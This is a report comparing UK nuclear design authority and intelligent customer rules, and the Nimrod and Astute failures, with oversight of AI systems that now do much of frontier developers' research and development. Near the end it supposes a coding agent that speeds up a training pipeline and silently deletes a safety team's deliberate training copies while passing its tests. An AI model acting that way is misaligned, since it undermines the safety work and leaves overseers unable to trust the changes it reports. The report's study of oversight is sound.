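# Design authority and intelligent customer capability when AI systems do the development work

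## What UK nuclear regulation requires of the organisation in charge

British regulators expect any organisation in charge of a nuclear plant to have a design authority and to be an intelligent customer. An organisation is an intelligent customer if it knows enough to specify the work it buys from others, supervise that work and judge whether to accept it. Its design authority is the part that understands the design of the plant as a whole and decides whether a change may go ahead. Regulators expect both because a company can own a dangerous plant and be legally responsible for it, yet no longer understand it.

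The same worry now applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They give much of the work of building those models to AI systems, so there may no longer be anyone on the staff who knows how a model came to be the way it is. British nuclear rules do not bind these companies as AI developers, but they provide a detailed standard for judging them.

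### Why a plant outlasts the people who understand it

The reasoning goes back to INSAG-19, *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), a short report by the safety group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

A reactor typically has a design life of 40 years, and its operator may extend that by decades. Several generations of staff come and go in that time. The plant probably also outlasts the careers of the engineers at the reactor vendor and the other design firms (World Nuclear Association, *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization*, 2017).

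Several firms design the plant. One engineers the whole, another supplies the reactor, others supply the steam generators and the electrical distribution, and each knows its own part best. At handover they give the operator many design documents, including safety justifications and manuals of design criteria. The IAEA group says plainly that this transfer is incomplete, because most of the specialised knowledge behind the design stays with the designers. Over a few decades, some of their firms will change hands or disappear.

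Meanwhile the plant keeps changing. Parts age, hardware and software go obsolete, standards move, and owners want more output for their money.

Suppose a plant needs to make an ordinary modification, replacing a pump that supplies cooling water when the normal supply fails. The pump's maker has closed and few spares are left, so the engineers want to fit a new model that moves the same amount of water. But the new motor draws more current as it starts. In an emergency, that current comes from a diesel generator that must also start several other machines, in a fixed order and within a fixed time. If nobody at the plant knows why that order was chosen thirty years ago, the engineers can fit a pump that seems suitable and discover only in an emergency that the generator cannot carry the load.

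The IAEA group says, in general terms, that whoever changes a plant needs to know its specifications, the compromises and assumptions its designers made, the reasons for the design, and how each part affects the others. An operator without that knowledge cannot foresee the effects of its decisions about modifications, operating procedures and even spare parts, which probably raises the chance of an accident. Changes also interact. For example, running a reactor at higher power and running it for longer between refuellings can each be acceptable alone, but together they can strain the same systems.

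The link between lost knowledge and more accidents is an inference, and the group gives no accident figures for it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at licensed nuclear sites in Great Britain, does name four cases in its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024): the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. It says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to all of them. However, it covers this in a single sentence, and the cases concern poor control of contractors in general rather than lost design knowledge specifically.

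The operator of a nuclear plant has to keep the knowledge of its design, whereas in aviation the manufacturer does this and needs its own approval as a design organisation and a certificate for each type of aircraft. The IAEA group gives several reasons for the difference. Regulators hold the operator responsible for the design as well as the running of the plant, and in most countries the law makes the licensee alone liable for damage from an accident. A plant is often a one-off mixture of reactor, other equipment and site, and the firms that designed it may have come together only for that job, so the operator is often the only organisation with a view of the whole. The group expected that fleets of identical reactors might one day bring the nuclear industry closer to the aviation model, and the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation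 of Nuclear Fleets* also suggests that the industry might learn from aerospace.

### The parts of the organisation and how they nest

The licensee is the organisation that holds the licence for a nuclear site. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), it must be a corporate body, and if another company owns it, it must still show that it is the "controlling mind" on the site, with authority of its own. Every licensee needs a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. For the pump, the safety case would contain a claim that a certain flow of water arrives within a certain number of seconds of a power failure, and the calculations and tests that support it.

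The nuclear baseline is the licensee's record of the posts, staff numbers and competences it needs to manage nuclear safety. It includes the core safety capability, which is the knowledge, experience and resources the licensee must keep in its own organisation to stay in control of safety at all times. The core safety capability includes both the intelligent customer function and the design authority.

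ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) defines the design authority by its responsibility for keeping the design sound over the whole life of the plant and by its having the knowledge to do so. The design authority rarely knows every component in depth, so for some parts of the plant it may appoint a responsible designer. This is an outside organisation, usually the original supplier, with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of that part and competence in designing it. The design authority must act as an intelligent customer of these firms. ONR gives this role its own name, design authority intelligent customer, because judging the firms' work takes specialist knowledge of the plant and the safety case.

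ONR calls a responsible designer "a key external resource" and does not count it towards the licensee's core safety capability, even where the relationship is permanent. In a new project, such a firm may hold much of the design knowledge at first. ONR then expects the licensee to have a plan to build up or bring in its own capability, so that the licensee's share grows and the designer's role shrinks as the project moves through construction into operation.

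Embedded contractors work for an outside employer, but the licensee trains them, tests their competence and puts them under its own arrangements, and it need not supervise them any differently from its employees. ONR lets them form part of the core safety capability and act as intelligent customers. It still regards direct employment as generally the most secure source of that capability, and it asks a licensee to justify its balance of employees and embedded contractors. Staff on loan from a parent company can count too, provided that they cannot all return to it and leave a gap in capability. An undated ONR inspection guide on control and supervision appears stricter. It includes intelligent customers and the in-house design authority among the posts that a licensee's staff should fill.

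### The five tasks of an intelligent customer

ONR breaks the intelligent customer's job into five tasks. It also gives its inspectors a list of what a licensee should be able to explain or show for any piece of contracted work. The tasks and the list correspond roughly as follows.

| Task | In the pump replacement | What the licensee should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| See where and when the plant needs work | Notice that spares are running out, early enough to plan the change | How it judges when it needs outside expertise |
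| Specify the work | State the flow, the starting time, the limit on starting current, the earthquake loads | How it arrived at the specification, and how the work bears on the safety case |
| Understand and set suitable standards | Pick the engineering codes and quality grade that match the pump's importance to safety | How it assessed the technical quality of the bids, and why this contractor suited this job |
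| Supervise and control the work | Witness factory tests and question the calculations while the contractor is still making them | How it watched for effects on nuclear safety, and how it decided that its watching was adequate |
| Review, evaluate and accept the work | Compare the results with the specification and the safety case, then take the pump or refuse it | How it satisfied itself about the quality of what it received |

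Several people normally share these tasks, and ONR treats the capability as belonging to the licensee as a whole. When someone with an intelligent customer role leaves mid-project, the licensee should formally hand the role to a successor. The licensee can adjust its effort to what is at stake, so a pump that cools a reactor gets closer attention than one that drains the car park. ONR regards the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and looks for board members trained for that role.

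### The seven principles for a design authority

An intelligent customer could perform all five tasks well and still buy a pump that overloads the generator, if it did not know about the starting sequence when it wrote the specification. The design authority exists to prevent such mistakes, and ONR sets out seven principles for it.

1. The design authority is a defined function inside the licensee, independent of operations, with a reporting line to the board. Operations managers want the plant running, and whoever rules on the new pump should not answer to them. A licensee may spread the function over several departments, but one head keeps oversight of the whole.
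2. It has the authority to approve or reject design changes and "concessions". A concession is permission to use an item that departs from its specification. If the pump arrives with a casing thinner than the licensee ordered, the contractor cannot simply wave it through.
3. It can understand the totality of the design and the safety case at every stage, from construction to decommissioning. This is the principle that catches the diesel generator.
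4. It can assess changes in how the plant runs as well as changes to its hardware, and it can recommend that operations change or stop. Suppose that the operators like the new pump and start using it for daily duty. The design authority needs to hear about that, because a pump that runs every day wears in ways that the safety case did not allow for.
5. Its knowledge, skills, experience and resources are up to date. ONR wants succession plans for any post that depends on a single person, and it wants informal knowledge in the records. If one engineer remembers why the machines start in that order, the licensee should get the reason written down before she retires.
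6. It regularly reassesses the design and the safety case without waiting for someone to propose a change, and it learns from other plants.
7. Where it lacks detailed, specialised knowledge of some system, it may assign that part to a responsible designer.

Submarine reactors and nuclear warheads have a different arrangement, in which the design authority is separate from the licensee.

The second principle depends on a working procedure for change. ONR's *Design Safety Assurance* (2023) lists the steps: recognise the change, understand its effect on safety, agree it at the right level of authority, control how people carry out and communicate the change, and update the documents. Staff at a busy plant can most easily miss the first step. If the engineers had booked the new pump as a spare part, nobody would have taken any of the later steps.

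The calculations behind the change normally pass through three people, an originator, a checker and an approver. ONR points out that a checker who follows the originator's method may confirm the arithmetic but miss a mistake in the method itself. A separate calculation by a different method usually gives more assurance, but it leaves the intermediate figures unchecked, which matters if somebody reuses them later. ONR also warns against adding further tiers of checking, because each extra signature can dilute the responsibility of earlier signatories.

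As conditions of the seventh principle, ONR expects a contract that obliges the responsible designer to maintain its knowledge and competence, and that lets the design authority, and ONR where appropriate, inspect whether it does. The designer should not settle matters with the plant's operators without involving the design authority. The licensee also needs a plan in case the designer goes bankrupt or a competitor buys it.

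### How much the licensee's own people must know

ONR uses the example of a contractor preparing a safety case for a licensee to show how much the licensee needs to know. The licensee must be competent to make sure that the contractor is suitably qualified and experienced (the UK nuclear standard of competence for people whose work may affect safety), follows an appropriate method, and uses the correct data and assumptions. It should know enough to understand the analysis's limitations and its implications for the safety case. It should also be able to question and challenge the contractor's work, show that it exercised control, and lead the presentation of the safety case arguments to the regulator. However, it "need not necessarily have the depth of knowledge required to undertake the detailed analysis".

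Reading the contractor's summary is therefore not enough, but nobody at the licensee has to be able to do the contractor's job. Suppose the contractor models the first minute after a power failure and reports that the generator can cope with the new pump. The licensee's engineer doesn't need to be able to build that model, but she does need to see that it assumes a generator at full voltage and machines that start exactly on time. She needs to ask what happens if the voltage sags or one machine starts late, and to recognise a bad answer. A rough hand calculation will help her, and ONR recommends simplified calculations as a sanity check on the output of design software. When an inspector asks why the new pump is acceptable, she should be able to make the argument herself, even if someone else supplies the detail.

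ONR's standard is reasonable but loose. ONR sets no measure of sufficient knowledge. It expects the licensee to judge how deep its knowledge must go and how many competent people it needs for each function, and then to defend that judgement. ONR also leaves open how long people can go on challenging a kind of analysis that none of them has done. Engineers who have done such analysis will usually ask better questions than engineers who have only read the reports, but ONR's wording doesn't oblige a licensee to employ anyone with that experience.

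ONR expects more of the design authority. It lists eight kinds of design knowledge that the authority should have, including the ability to reproduce the design calculations if necessary, though it accepts that a close contract with a responsible designer will normally provide this ability.

ONR and the IAEA group agree almost word for word that the design authority may assign parts of the design but cannot delegate its overall responsibility, and so must know enough about every part to understand what the responsible designers tell it and how their work affects the rest of the plant. The pump example shows why this matters in practice. One firm can truthfully report that the pump is sound and another that the generator meets its specification, because the problem is in how the two work together, which neither contract covers.

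### What is law and what is guidance

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 binds. A site in Great Britain needs a licence before anyone uses it to install or operate a reactor or certain other nuclear installations, and the Act requires ONR to attach to the licence the conditions that safety calls for. The licensee must make sure that it complies with them, and it cannot pass that duty to a contractor. ONR lists 36 conditions, four of which carry most of the weight here:

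- Condition 10 requires adequate arrangements for training everyone on the site who has responsibility for operations that may affect safety.
- Condition 12 requires arrangements under which only suitably qualified and experienced people perform duties that may affect safety.
- Condition 17 requires adequate quality management for all matters that may affect safety, including contractors' work.
- Condition 36 requires adequate money and people to operate the site safely, and control over changes to the organisation that could affect safety.

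Other conditions apply to particular kinds of work. The pump replacement, for instance, falls under condition 22, on modifications to existing plant.

All four conditions in the list are among the eight that ONR calls building blocks. An applicant must have its arrangements for these eight ready when it enters the licensing process, but arrangements for matters such as commissioning and operation can come later. It does not need its full staff by then, but it must have credible plans to develop the organisation before ONR grants the licence. ONR may also have it work for a time as though it held the licence, to test its arrangements.

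According to ONR's summaries, these conditions concern training, competence, quality management and resources. The detail on design authorities and intelligent customers comes from ONR's technical assessment guides, which are advice to inspectors on what the "adequate" arrangements required by law tend to look like. A licensee may use other names and structures if it can show that somebody performs the functions. ONR describes its design authority guide as its "view of good practice" and expects a new facility to satisfy it. The licensee of an existing plant should compare its arrangements with the guide and make improvements where reasonably practicable.

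ONR applies the guides in proportion to the hazard and also considers how novel and uncertain the design is. A small research reactor with a handful of staff can rely more on outside technical support than a power station can. The standard may change. A government task force recommended wide-ranging reforms of nuclear regulation in November 2025, and ONR warned in April 2026 that the government's response could significantly change the regime for new nuclear programmes.

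These requirements do not apply to a company merely because it develops AI. The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 apply to all employers in Great Britain, including AI companies, but training a model requires no nuclear site licence, so no licence conditions apply and ONR has nothing to inspect. A developer that built and ran its own reactor in Great Britain to power a data centre would need a licence, and ONR would then require it to have a design authority for the reactor, but not for its AI models.

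## How defence arranges it, and what happened when the capability was lost

A civil nuclear licensee has its own design authority, but a shipyard or weapons factory that works on submarine reactors or nuclear warheads does not have one for the reactor or warhead itself. A separate body in the Ministry of Defence controls that design, and ONR expects the licensee to "co-operate intelligently" with it. One organisation therefore knows the design while another controls the site, and the defence rules exist largely to keep the two connected. The ministry has also twice failed badly at judging its suppliers' work, with an aircraft and with a class of submarines, and both failures are publicly documented in detail.

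### Why the design authority is outside the licensee

A submarine reactor moves from site to site. BAE Systems builds the boats at Barrow, another company refits them at Devonport and the navy operates them from the Clyde. If each kept its own version of the design, nobody could be sure that a change made at one site would suit the others.

The design also has to satisfy needs that may not be apparent at a single site. ONR's *Regulation of Great Britain's Defence Nuclear Programme* (2024), a guide for inspectors, gives an example it admits is extreme. Extra cooling systems, each with its own pipes through the hull, might make a submarine safer during maintenance in dock, but every extra hole in the hull would leave the crew more exposed to combat damage at sea.

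ONR has agreed with the ministry that it will not seek to change the design of a submarine reactor or a warhead, and the law stops licence conditions from affecting warhead design. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), part of the ministry, regulates both designs and the people responsible for them. ONR and DNSR's *Letter of Understanding* (2026) divides the rest of the work. ONR leads on nuclear hazards at licensed sites, DNSR leads on the safety of the reactor and the weapon throughout their lives, and each may rely on the other's assurance. At the weapons factories, ONR's legal powers end at the point where fissile material comes close to explosives.

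ONR still tells its inspectors not to accept DNSR's assurances without some questioning. The inspectors are in much the same position as a licensee reviewing a contractor's report.

### What the defence rules require

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *DSA02-DNSR Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) contains the binding rules. Thirty-six of its conditions match the 36 civil licence conditions as far as possible, and others cover matters that a site licence leaves out, such as reactors that travel.

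The biggest difference is that ONR licenses a company, whereas DNSR authorises a particular post, whose holder cannot delegate the accountability "in whole or in part, formally or informally". The head of the Nuclear Propulsion Project Team has design authority responsibilities for reactors, and the managing director for warheads has them for weapons. DNSR regulates both posts as formally as it regulates the people who run a plant from day to day, because it regards design as fundamental to safety throughout the life of a reactor or weapon.

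One condition deals with design directly. The post-holder must have adequate arrangements to control the design, document the case for its safety and send that case to DNSR, and keep to a set of safety principles that reflect ministry policy. The arrangements should split the design work into stages where appropriate, and DNSR can require its consent before the next stage begins. DNSR can also approve the arrangements, after which the post-holder may not change them without its agreement.

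Other conditions apply later in the life of a reactor or weapon. The design authority needs DNSR's permission before it approves a reactor or weapon for others to operate or use. It must have arrangements to co-operate with the other authorised post-holders and the responsible designers, and the other post-holders must co-operate with it. Under the counterpart of civil condition 36, it must also grade any reorganisation by its importance to safety, and DNSR can order it to halt one. The power to halt a reorganisation would have been useful in both cases below, since each followed cuts and restructuring.

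In the accompanying guidance, *DSA03–DNSR Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, like ONR, expects the design authority to act as an intelligent customer. The design authority should also do enough research to keep its own expertise current.

Rolls-Royce is the responsible designer for submarine reactors. It works under contract to the ministry's reactor design authority, and DNSR does not authorise it directly. The arrangement for warheads is tighter. AWE, which makes them, has its own design authority role, which DNSR authorises as part of the overall design authority for the weapon. AWE's design organisation is the responsible designer.

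A firm of that size already reviews its own work, and the ministry may want to take credit for those reviews to avoid doing everything twice. DNSR allows this but looks for several safeguards:

- The ministry's post-holder keeps the power of approval at all times and can show an intelligent customer capability to support it.
- The safety documents identify where they rely on the firm's internal reviews, and how the post-holder contributed to those reviews and oversaw them.
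- At each stage of the project the design authority commissions an independent peer review of the safety analysis, from people outside the organisation doing the work. It then has to show that it has taken ownership of the analysis.
- The project passes a design milestone when the post-holder approves the stage. The firm's completion of one of its own internal processes does not count.

DNSR also says that building should not start until the design and the calculations behind it are complete. It accepts that a project may need to order some components early, but says that such orders should be exceptional and that the project should identify them near the start.

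The ministry also depends on some components and information that it receives from the United States under long-standing agreements. DNSR may assess the safety claims that come with them, and it requires its authorised post-holders to understand any limits on how the items may be used, even though the items come from abroad.

These rules have two weak points. If the ministry's design authority has few qualified people, the guidance lets it bring in outside help, and gives the responsible designer as an example of a source. The ministry would still make the decision, but it might be asking a firm to help judge that firm's own work. An independent peer review reduces this problem only if somebody at the ministry can understand the review.

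The other weak point is independence. DNSR's authority comes from the Secretary of State for Defence, who also makes the final decision on appeals against its enforcement. Under the 2021 guidance, an activity DNSR has prohibited must stay stopped during an appeal "unless an operational imperative exists". The 2024 regulations have the same rule without the exception.

The arrangement may not last. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended merging DNSR into ONR, and the UK government's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* says the merger is under way, with safeguards for national security. DNSR was still a separate regulator in March 2026, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*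 (2026) reports that the government expects to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the legislation in time.

Military aviation divides the work differently. Under the rules of the Military Aviation Authority, each type of aircraft has a type airworthiness authority, a named official in the ministry, usually in the team that buys and supports the aircraft. This official is personally accountable for the soundness of the type's design. To do the design work, companies need the regulator's approval as design organisations, based on their competence and procedures. They keep the detailed knowledge, and the official has to know enough to accept or refuse what they propose. Senior officers in the operating services, called aviation duty holders, answer separately for the risk to life when the aircraft flies. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010,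 after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft found that its previous arrangements had failed.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over southern Afghanistan, about a minute and a half after it finished refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people aboard.

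Fuel had either overflowed during refuelling or leaked, and had collected in a compartment next to a fuel tank. A duct carrying very hot air from the engines ran through the same compartment, which had no fire detector or extinguisher. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's independent inquiry, traced the danger to three design decisions. The original design of about 1969 included the hot duct. In about 1979 the aircraft gained an air-conditioning unit fed by the same hot air, and in about 1989 it gained permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. A design authority exists to catch this kind of interaction between changes.

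The ministry had an opportunity to catch the fire risk between 2001 and 2005, when it had a safety case prepared for the Nimrod. BAE Systems did the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team oversaw BAE and completed the last phase, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as its independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

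He also found that the project team had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage. His findings fit ONR's five tasks quite well, although he did not work from them.

The first task is to see where work is needed. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork confirming what they already believed. In November 2004, when the safety case was in its final stages, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have prompted a much harder look at the hot-air system.

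The team was also poor at specifying the work. It did not make sure that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and knew how it behaved in service, were involved enough in BAE's analysis. It also did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser, but the team had not clearly defined what QinetiQ was supposed to check.

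As for setting standards, the team had a perfectly good document in its own safety management plan. It did not follow it.

A relatively junior member of the team supervised BAE's work, and his seniors gave him too little oversight. Nobody checked the work adequately while it was under way. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had planned the job badly and rushed it, and that its reports contained errors of fact, analysis and risk grading. A customer who checked the work in progress would probably have noticed at least some of these problems.

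The worst failures came at acceptance. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and about 30 per cent "unclassified" (not graded for risk). The fire hazard from the hot duct, number 73, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression at the 2004 handover meetings that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much was outstanding. But the reports showed the open hazards, and the project team had not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representative had not read them before the key meeting, yet QinetiQ supported the sign-off.

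The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself. The ministry's list included a description of hazard 73, which probably destroyed XV230, but the team graded it "tolerable" on reasoning that Haddon-Cave considered badly flawed.

David Hill, a retired ministry engineer who has written several books on military air accidents, has disputed this history in print. Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on cuts and reorganisation after the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. Hill argues that the ministry had stopped applying its own airworthiness rules properly by the early 1990s, and that internal reports had warned it about this at the time. If he is right, the safety case was still flawed, but Haddon-Cave was too lenient on the earlier system and too hard on the people who inherited its problems. The loss of capability would also have begun several years earlier and been more serious,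 because the project team would have been working in an organisation that had long since lost its knowledge of good practice.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, draws a different lesson in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that this bias comes from the task as much as from carelessness. On her view, even a more diligent team might have missed the danger unless someone had the job of showing that the Nimrod was unsafe. Haddon-Cave partly agreed. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them much shorter and "home-grown", so that the people who live with the risk do more of the thinking.

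His claim that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft is also a judgement about something that did not happen. It is plausible, since the hot duct was already on the list of hazards and a careful engineer could have followed it up, but nobody can be certain that the ministry would have acted in time on what the engineer found.

The complaint about paperwork persists. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended that safety cases return to their original purpose as documents for the duty holder's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

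### How Britain lost and rebuilt its submarine design skills

The Astute submarine programme shows more clearly how an organisation loses this capability, although its delays caused no deaths. The main account is *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (2011), by John Schank and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute.

For earlier classes of submarine, the ministry's own large technical staff took a leading part in the design and watched the shipyard closely. During the 1990s the ministry decided to transfer much of that responsibility to industry. In 1997 it signed a contract that made GEC-Marconi, which owned the shipyard at Barrow, responsible for designing as well as building the first three Astute boats. The ministry cut its technical staff and took a more distant role, on the theory that a contractor carrying the risk would have a strong incentive to manage it well.

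The contractor was losing its skills at the same time. The Barrow yard had designed the previous class, the Vanguard submarines that carry Trident missiles, mainly in the 1980s. There was then little design work for several years, and experienced people retired or found other jobs. The yard's workforce fell from about 13,000 to about 3,000. BAE Systems took over the yard and the contract in 1999.

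So the ministry had handed the company the job of understanding the design just as the company was becoming less able to do it. Either loss alone might have been manageable, because a strong ministry team could have seen that the yard was in trouble, and a strong yard could have coped with an inattentive customer.

Both sides had expected Astute to be a modest development of the older Trafalgar class, but it became a substantially new design around a larger reactor. The yard had trouble adapting its new computer-aided design software to submarines. Construction started in 2001 with much of the detailed design incomplete, so the builders ended up waiting for the designers. DNSR's current advice to finish the design before building applies only to the reactor, but the Astute programme illustrates why it is sensible.

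By 2003 the contract was unworkable, so the ministry and BAE renegotiated it. The ministry added about £430 million and BAE took a charge of £250 million. Costs kept rising, and in its *Major Projects Report 2009* the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, put the forecast cost of the first three boats at about £3.9 billion. That was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, more than the ministry had originally approved, and the programme was 57 months late.

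Lost expertise explains only part of this. The original price was optimistic, the software caused separate problems, and a new class of nuclear submarine is difficult for anybody. RAND does not say how many of the 57 months each cause accounts for, and probably nobody could. It argues that a better-informed customer would have recognised the problems sooner and probably would not have signed a contract on those assumptions.

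The recovery relied on Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, which sent experienced designers and managers to help BAE finish the design and reorganise the work. The ministry also put more of its own people back into overseeing the programme, including at the shipyard. Even so, the navy did not commission the first boat until August 2010, seven years after the rescue began. To avoid another rescue, RAND recommended keeping design teams in work between one class and the next and keeping enough technical experts in government, even when no new submarine is on order and keeping them looks expensive.

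Electric Boat could help because it had designed a new class of its own, the Virginia submarines, during the same period. Britain had no second submarine yard to turn to. A frontier AI developer whose staff no longer understood how its models were made could try to hire people who did, but there might be very few of them if its competitors had delegated the same work to AI systems in the same years.

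### How far two failures can be trusted as a guide

An inspector who asked to see the Nimrod documents would have found a safety management plan, a numbered list of hazards, a specialist contractor, an adviser described as independent and records of the meetings where everyone agreed to proceed. Checking that these existed would not have revealed the problem. The inspector could have found it with little effort by picking one serious hazard and asking the person who accepted it to explain the physical danger, the evidence and the reason for the grade, because those questions are hard to answer with paperwork alone.

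The Astute case is better evidence of how long lost expertise takes to rebuild. The ministry could cut its technical staff in a few budget rounds, but getting the expertise back took years and required help from a foreign company that had never stopped doing the work. A duty holder that plans to rebuild its knowledge when a problem appears should therefore expect to face the problem before it has recovered that knowledge.

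Neither case shows how often outsourcing goes wrong, and neither inquiry was designed to. Haddon-Cave was investigating a crash, and RAND was looking for lessons in a programme already notorious for its delays. Contractors do a great deal of safety analysis and design work that ends without an accident or a scandal, and some of their customers are surely no more attentive than the Nimrod team was. To estimate the risk, someone would need to know how many customers are that inattentive and how many of them have had no accident or scandal.

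## Whether an AI system counts as staff, contractor, designer or tool

An inspector at a frontier developer would have to decide which category its AI systems belong to before asking what its staff know, because ONR expects more knowledge from people who use a tool than from people who hire a firm. An engineer who runs a calculation on design software has to understand the design herself, whereas a licensee with a responsible designer can leave much of the detail to that company. The choice of category matters because the largest developers report that AI systems do a great deal of their work.

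### How much of the development work AI systems do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have quoted 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 per cent counts only lines that went into production. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, because it cannot trace every line that Claude wrote and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from automatic tools rather than people.

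In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which covers more of the work of building a model than writing code. It rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI system "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so AL3 alone accounted for roughly two-thirds. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would find a problem, then develop,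 test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work with tools, such as writing code or running experiments. Running time does not measure useful output, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks and found that very little of it was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people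 still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

All of these figures come from the developers. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Redwood Research, an outside group, doubted an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

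METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, also questioned Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on some unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. The review assessed the argument about risk, not the share of code, but it is a reason to want outsiders to check the other figures too. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

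Even perfect figures would not show who understands the work. An engineer who directs an agent closely and reads everything it produces can know the code as well as if she had typed it, but she can also type code without understanding it, by copying an old file. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that, across the field, existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace with its acceleration.

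The evidence on whether staff understand the code Claude writes is limited and mixed. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as human code, and the company's idea of good code includes being clear enough for another engineer to build on. But one employee told colleagues they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks that Anthropic chose to publish, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

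At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. That surely saved time, but it probably also removed one of the ways people who understood the research infrastructure taught others about it.

### How ONR's categories would apply

Suppose a developer's safety team has repeated a few thousand documents many times in the training data because the repetition makes the model better at refusing dangerous requests. Someone asks an agent to speed up the training pipeline (the data, code, reward signals, settings and tests that produce a model). The agent rewrites the step that removes duplicate documents. The new version runs faster and passes its tests, but it also removes the safety team's copies. Who should have known that those copies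 were deliberate?

Under ONR's rules, whether an AI system qualifies depends on the category. An ordinary employee is a person with a contract of employment, so an AI system cannot be one. That leaves four possibilities.

ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or individual that provides a product or service under a commercial contract, and that is neither employed by the licensee nor on loan from its parent company. This definition works well enough if a developer buys its coding agents from another company, because the supplier is the contractor and the model is its product. It does not cover a model that the developer built itself, since there is no contract and no other party. ONR also expects a contractor's staff to be as well qualified as the licensee's own would be in the same role. It regards contractors as sharing legal accountability for the safety of their operations on the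 site, but a model cannot share that accountability.

The contractor rules would still be useful to a developer. ONR expects a licensee to have a policy on which work it does itself and which it gives to others, and to have considered the long-term effects on safety. It recognises that an established licensee's use of contractors "may have increased, without a coherent policy", and the licensee must then justify what it is doing. A developer whose AI-led share of research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months could easily be in that position. In the example, the developer would have to specify that the deliberate copies must survive, and then check that they had.

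The most convenient category for a developer would be the embedded contractor, because embedded contractors can count towards the core safety capability and act as an intelligent customer. An AI system classed this way could judge other AI systems' work on the company's behalf. In the example, the agent itself would have to know why the copies were there, as a properly trained member of staff should.

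But ONR has individuals in mind. Its *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) says such workers should be subject to the licensee's processes for competence assurance, line management, discipline and succession planning. A developer can test a model before giving it work and can restrict what it may do, but it is much less clear what disciplining a model would involve. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, many of them presumably copies of a few models, so one misunderstanding could recur in thousands of places at once.

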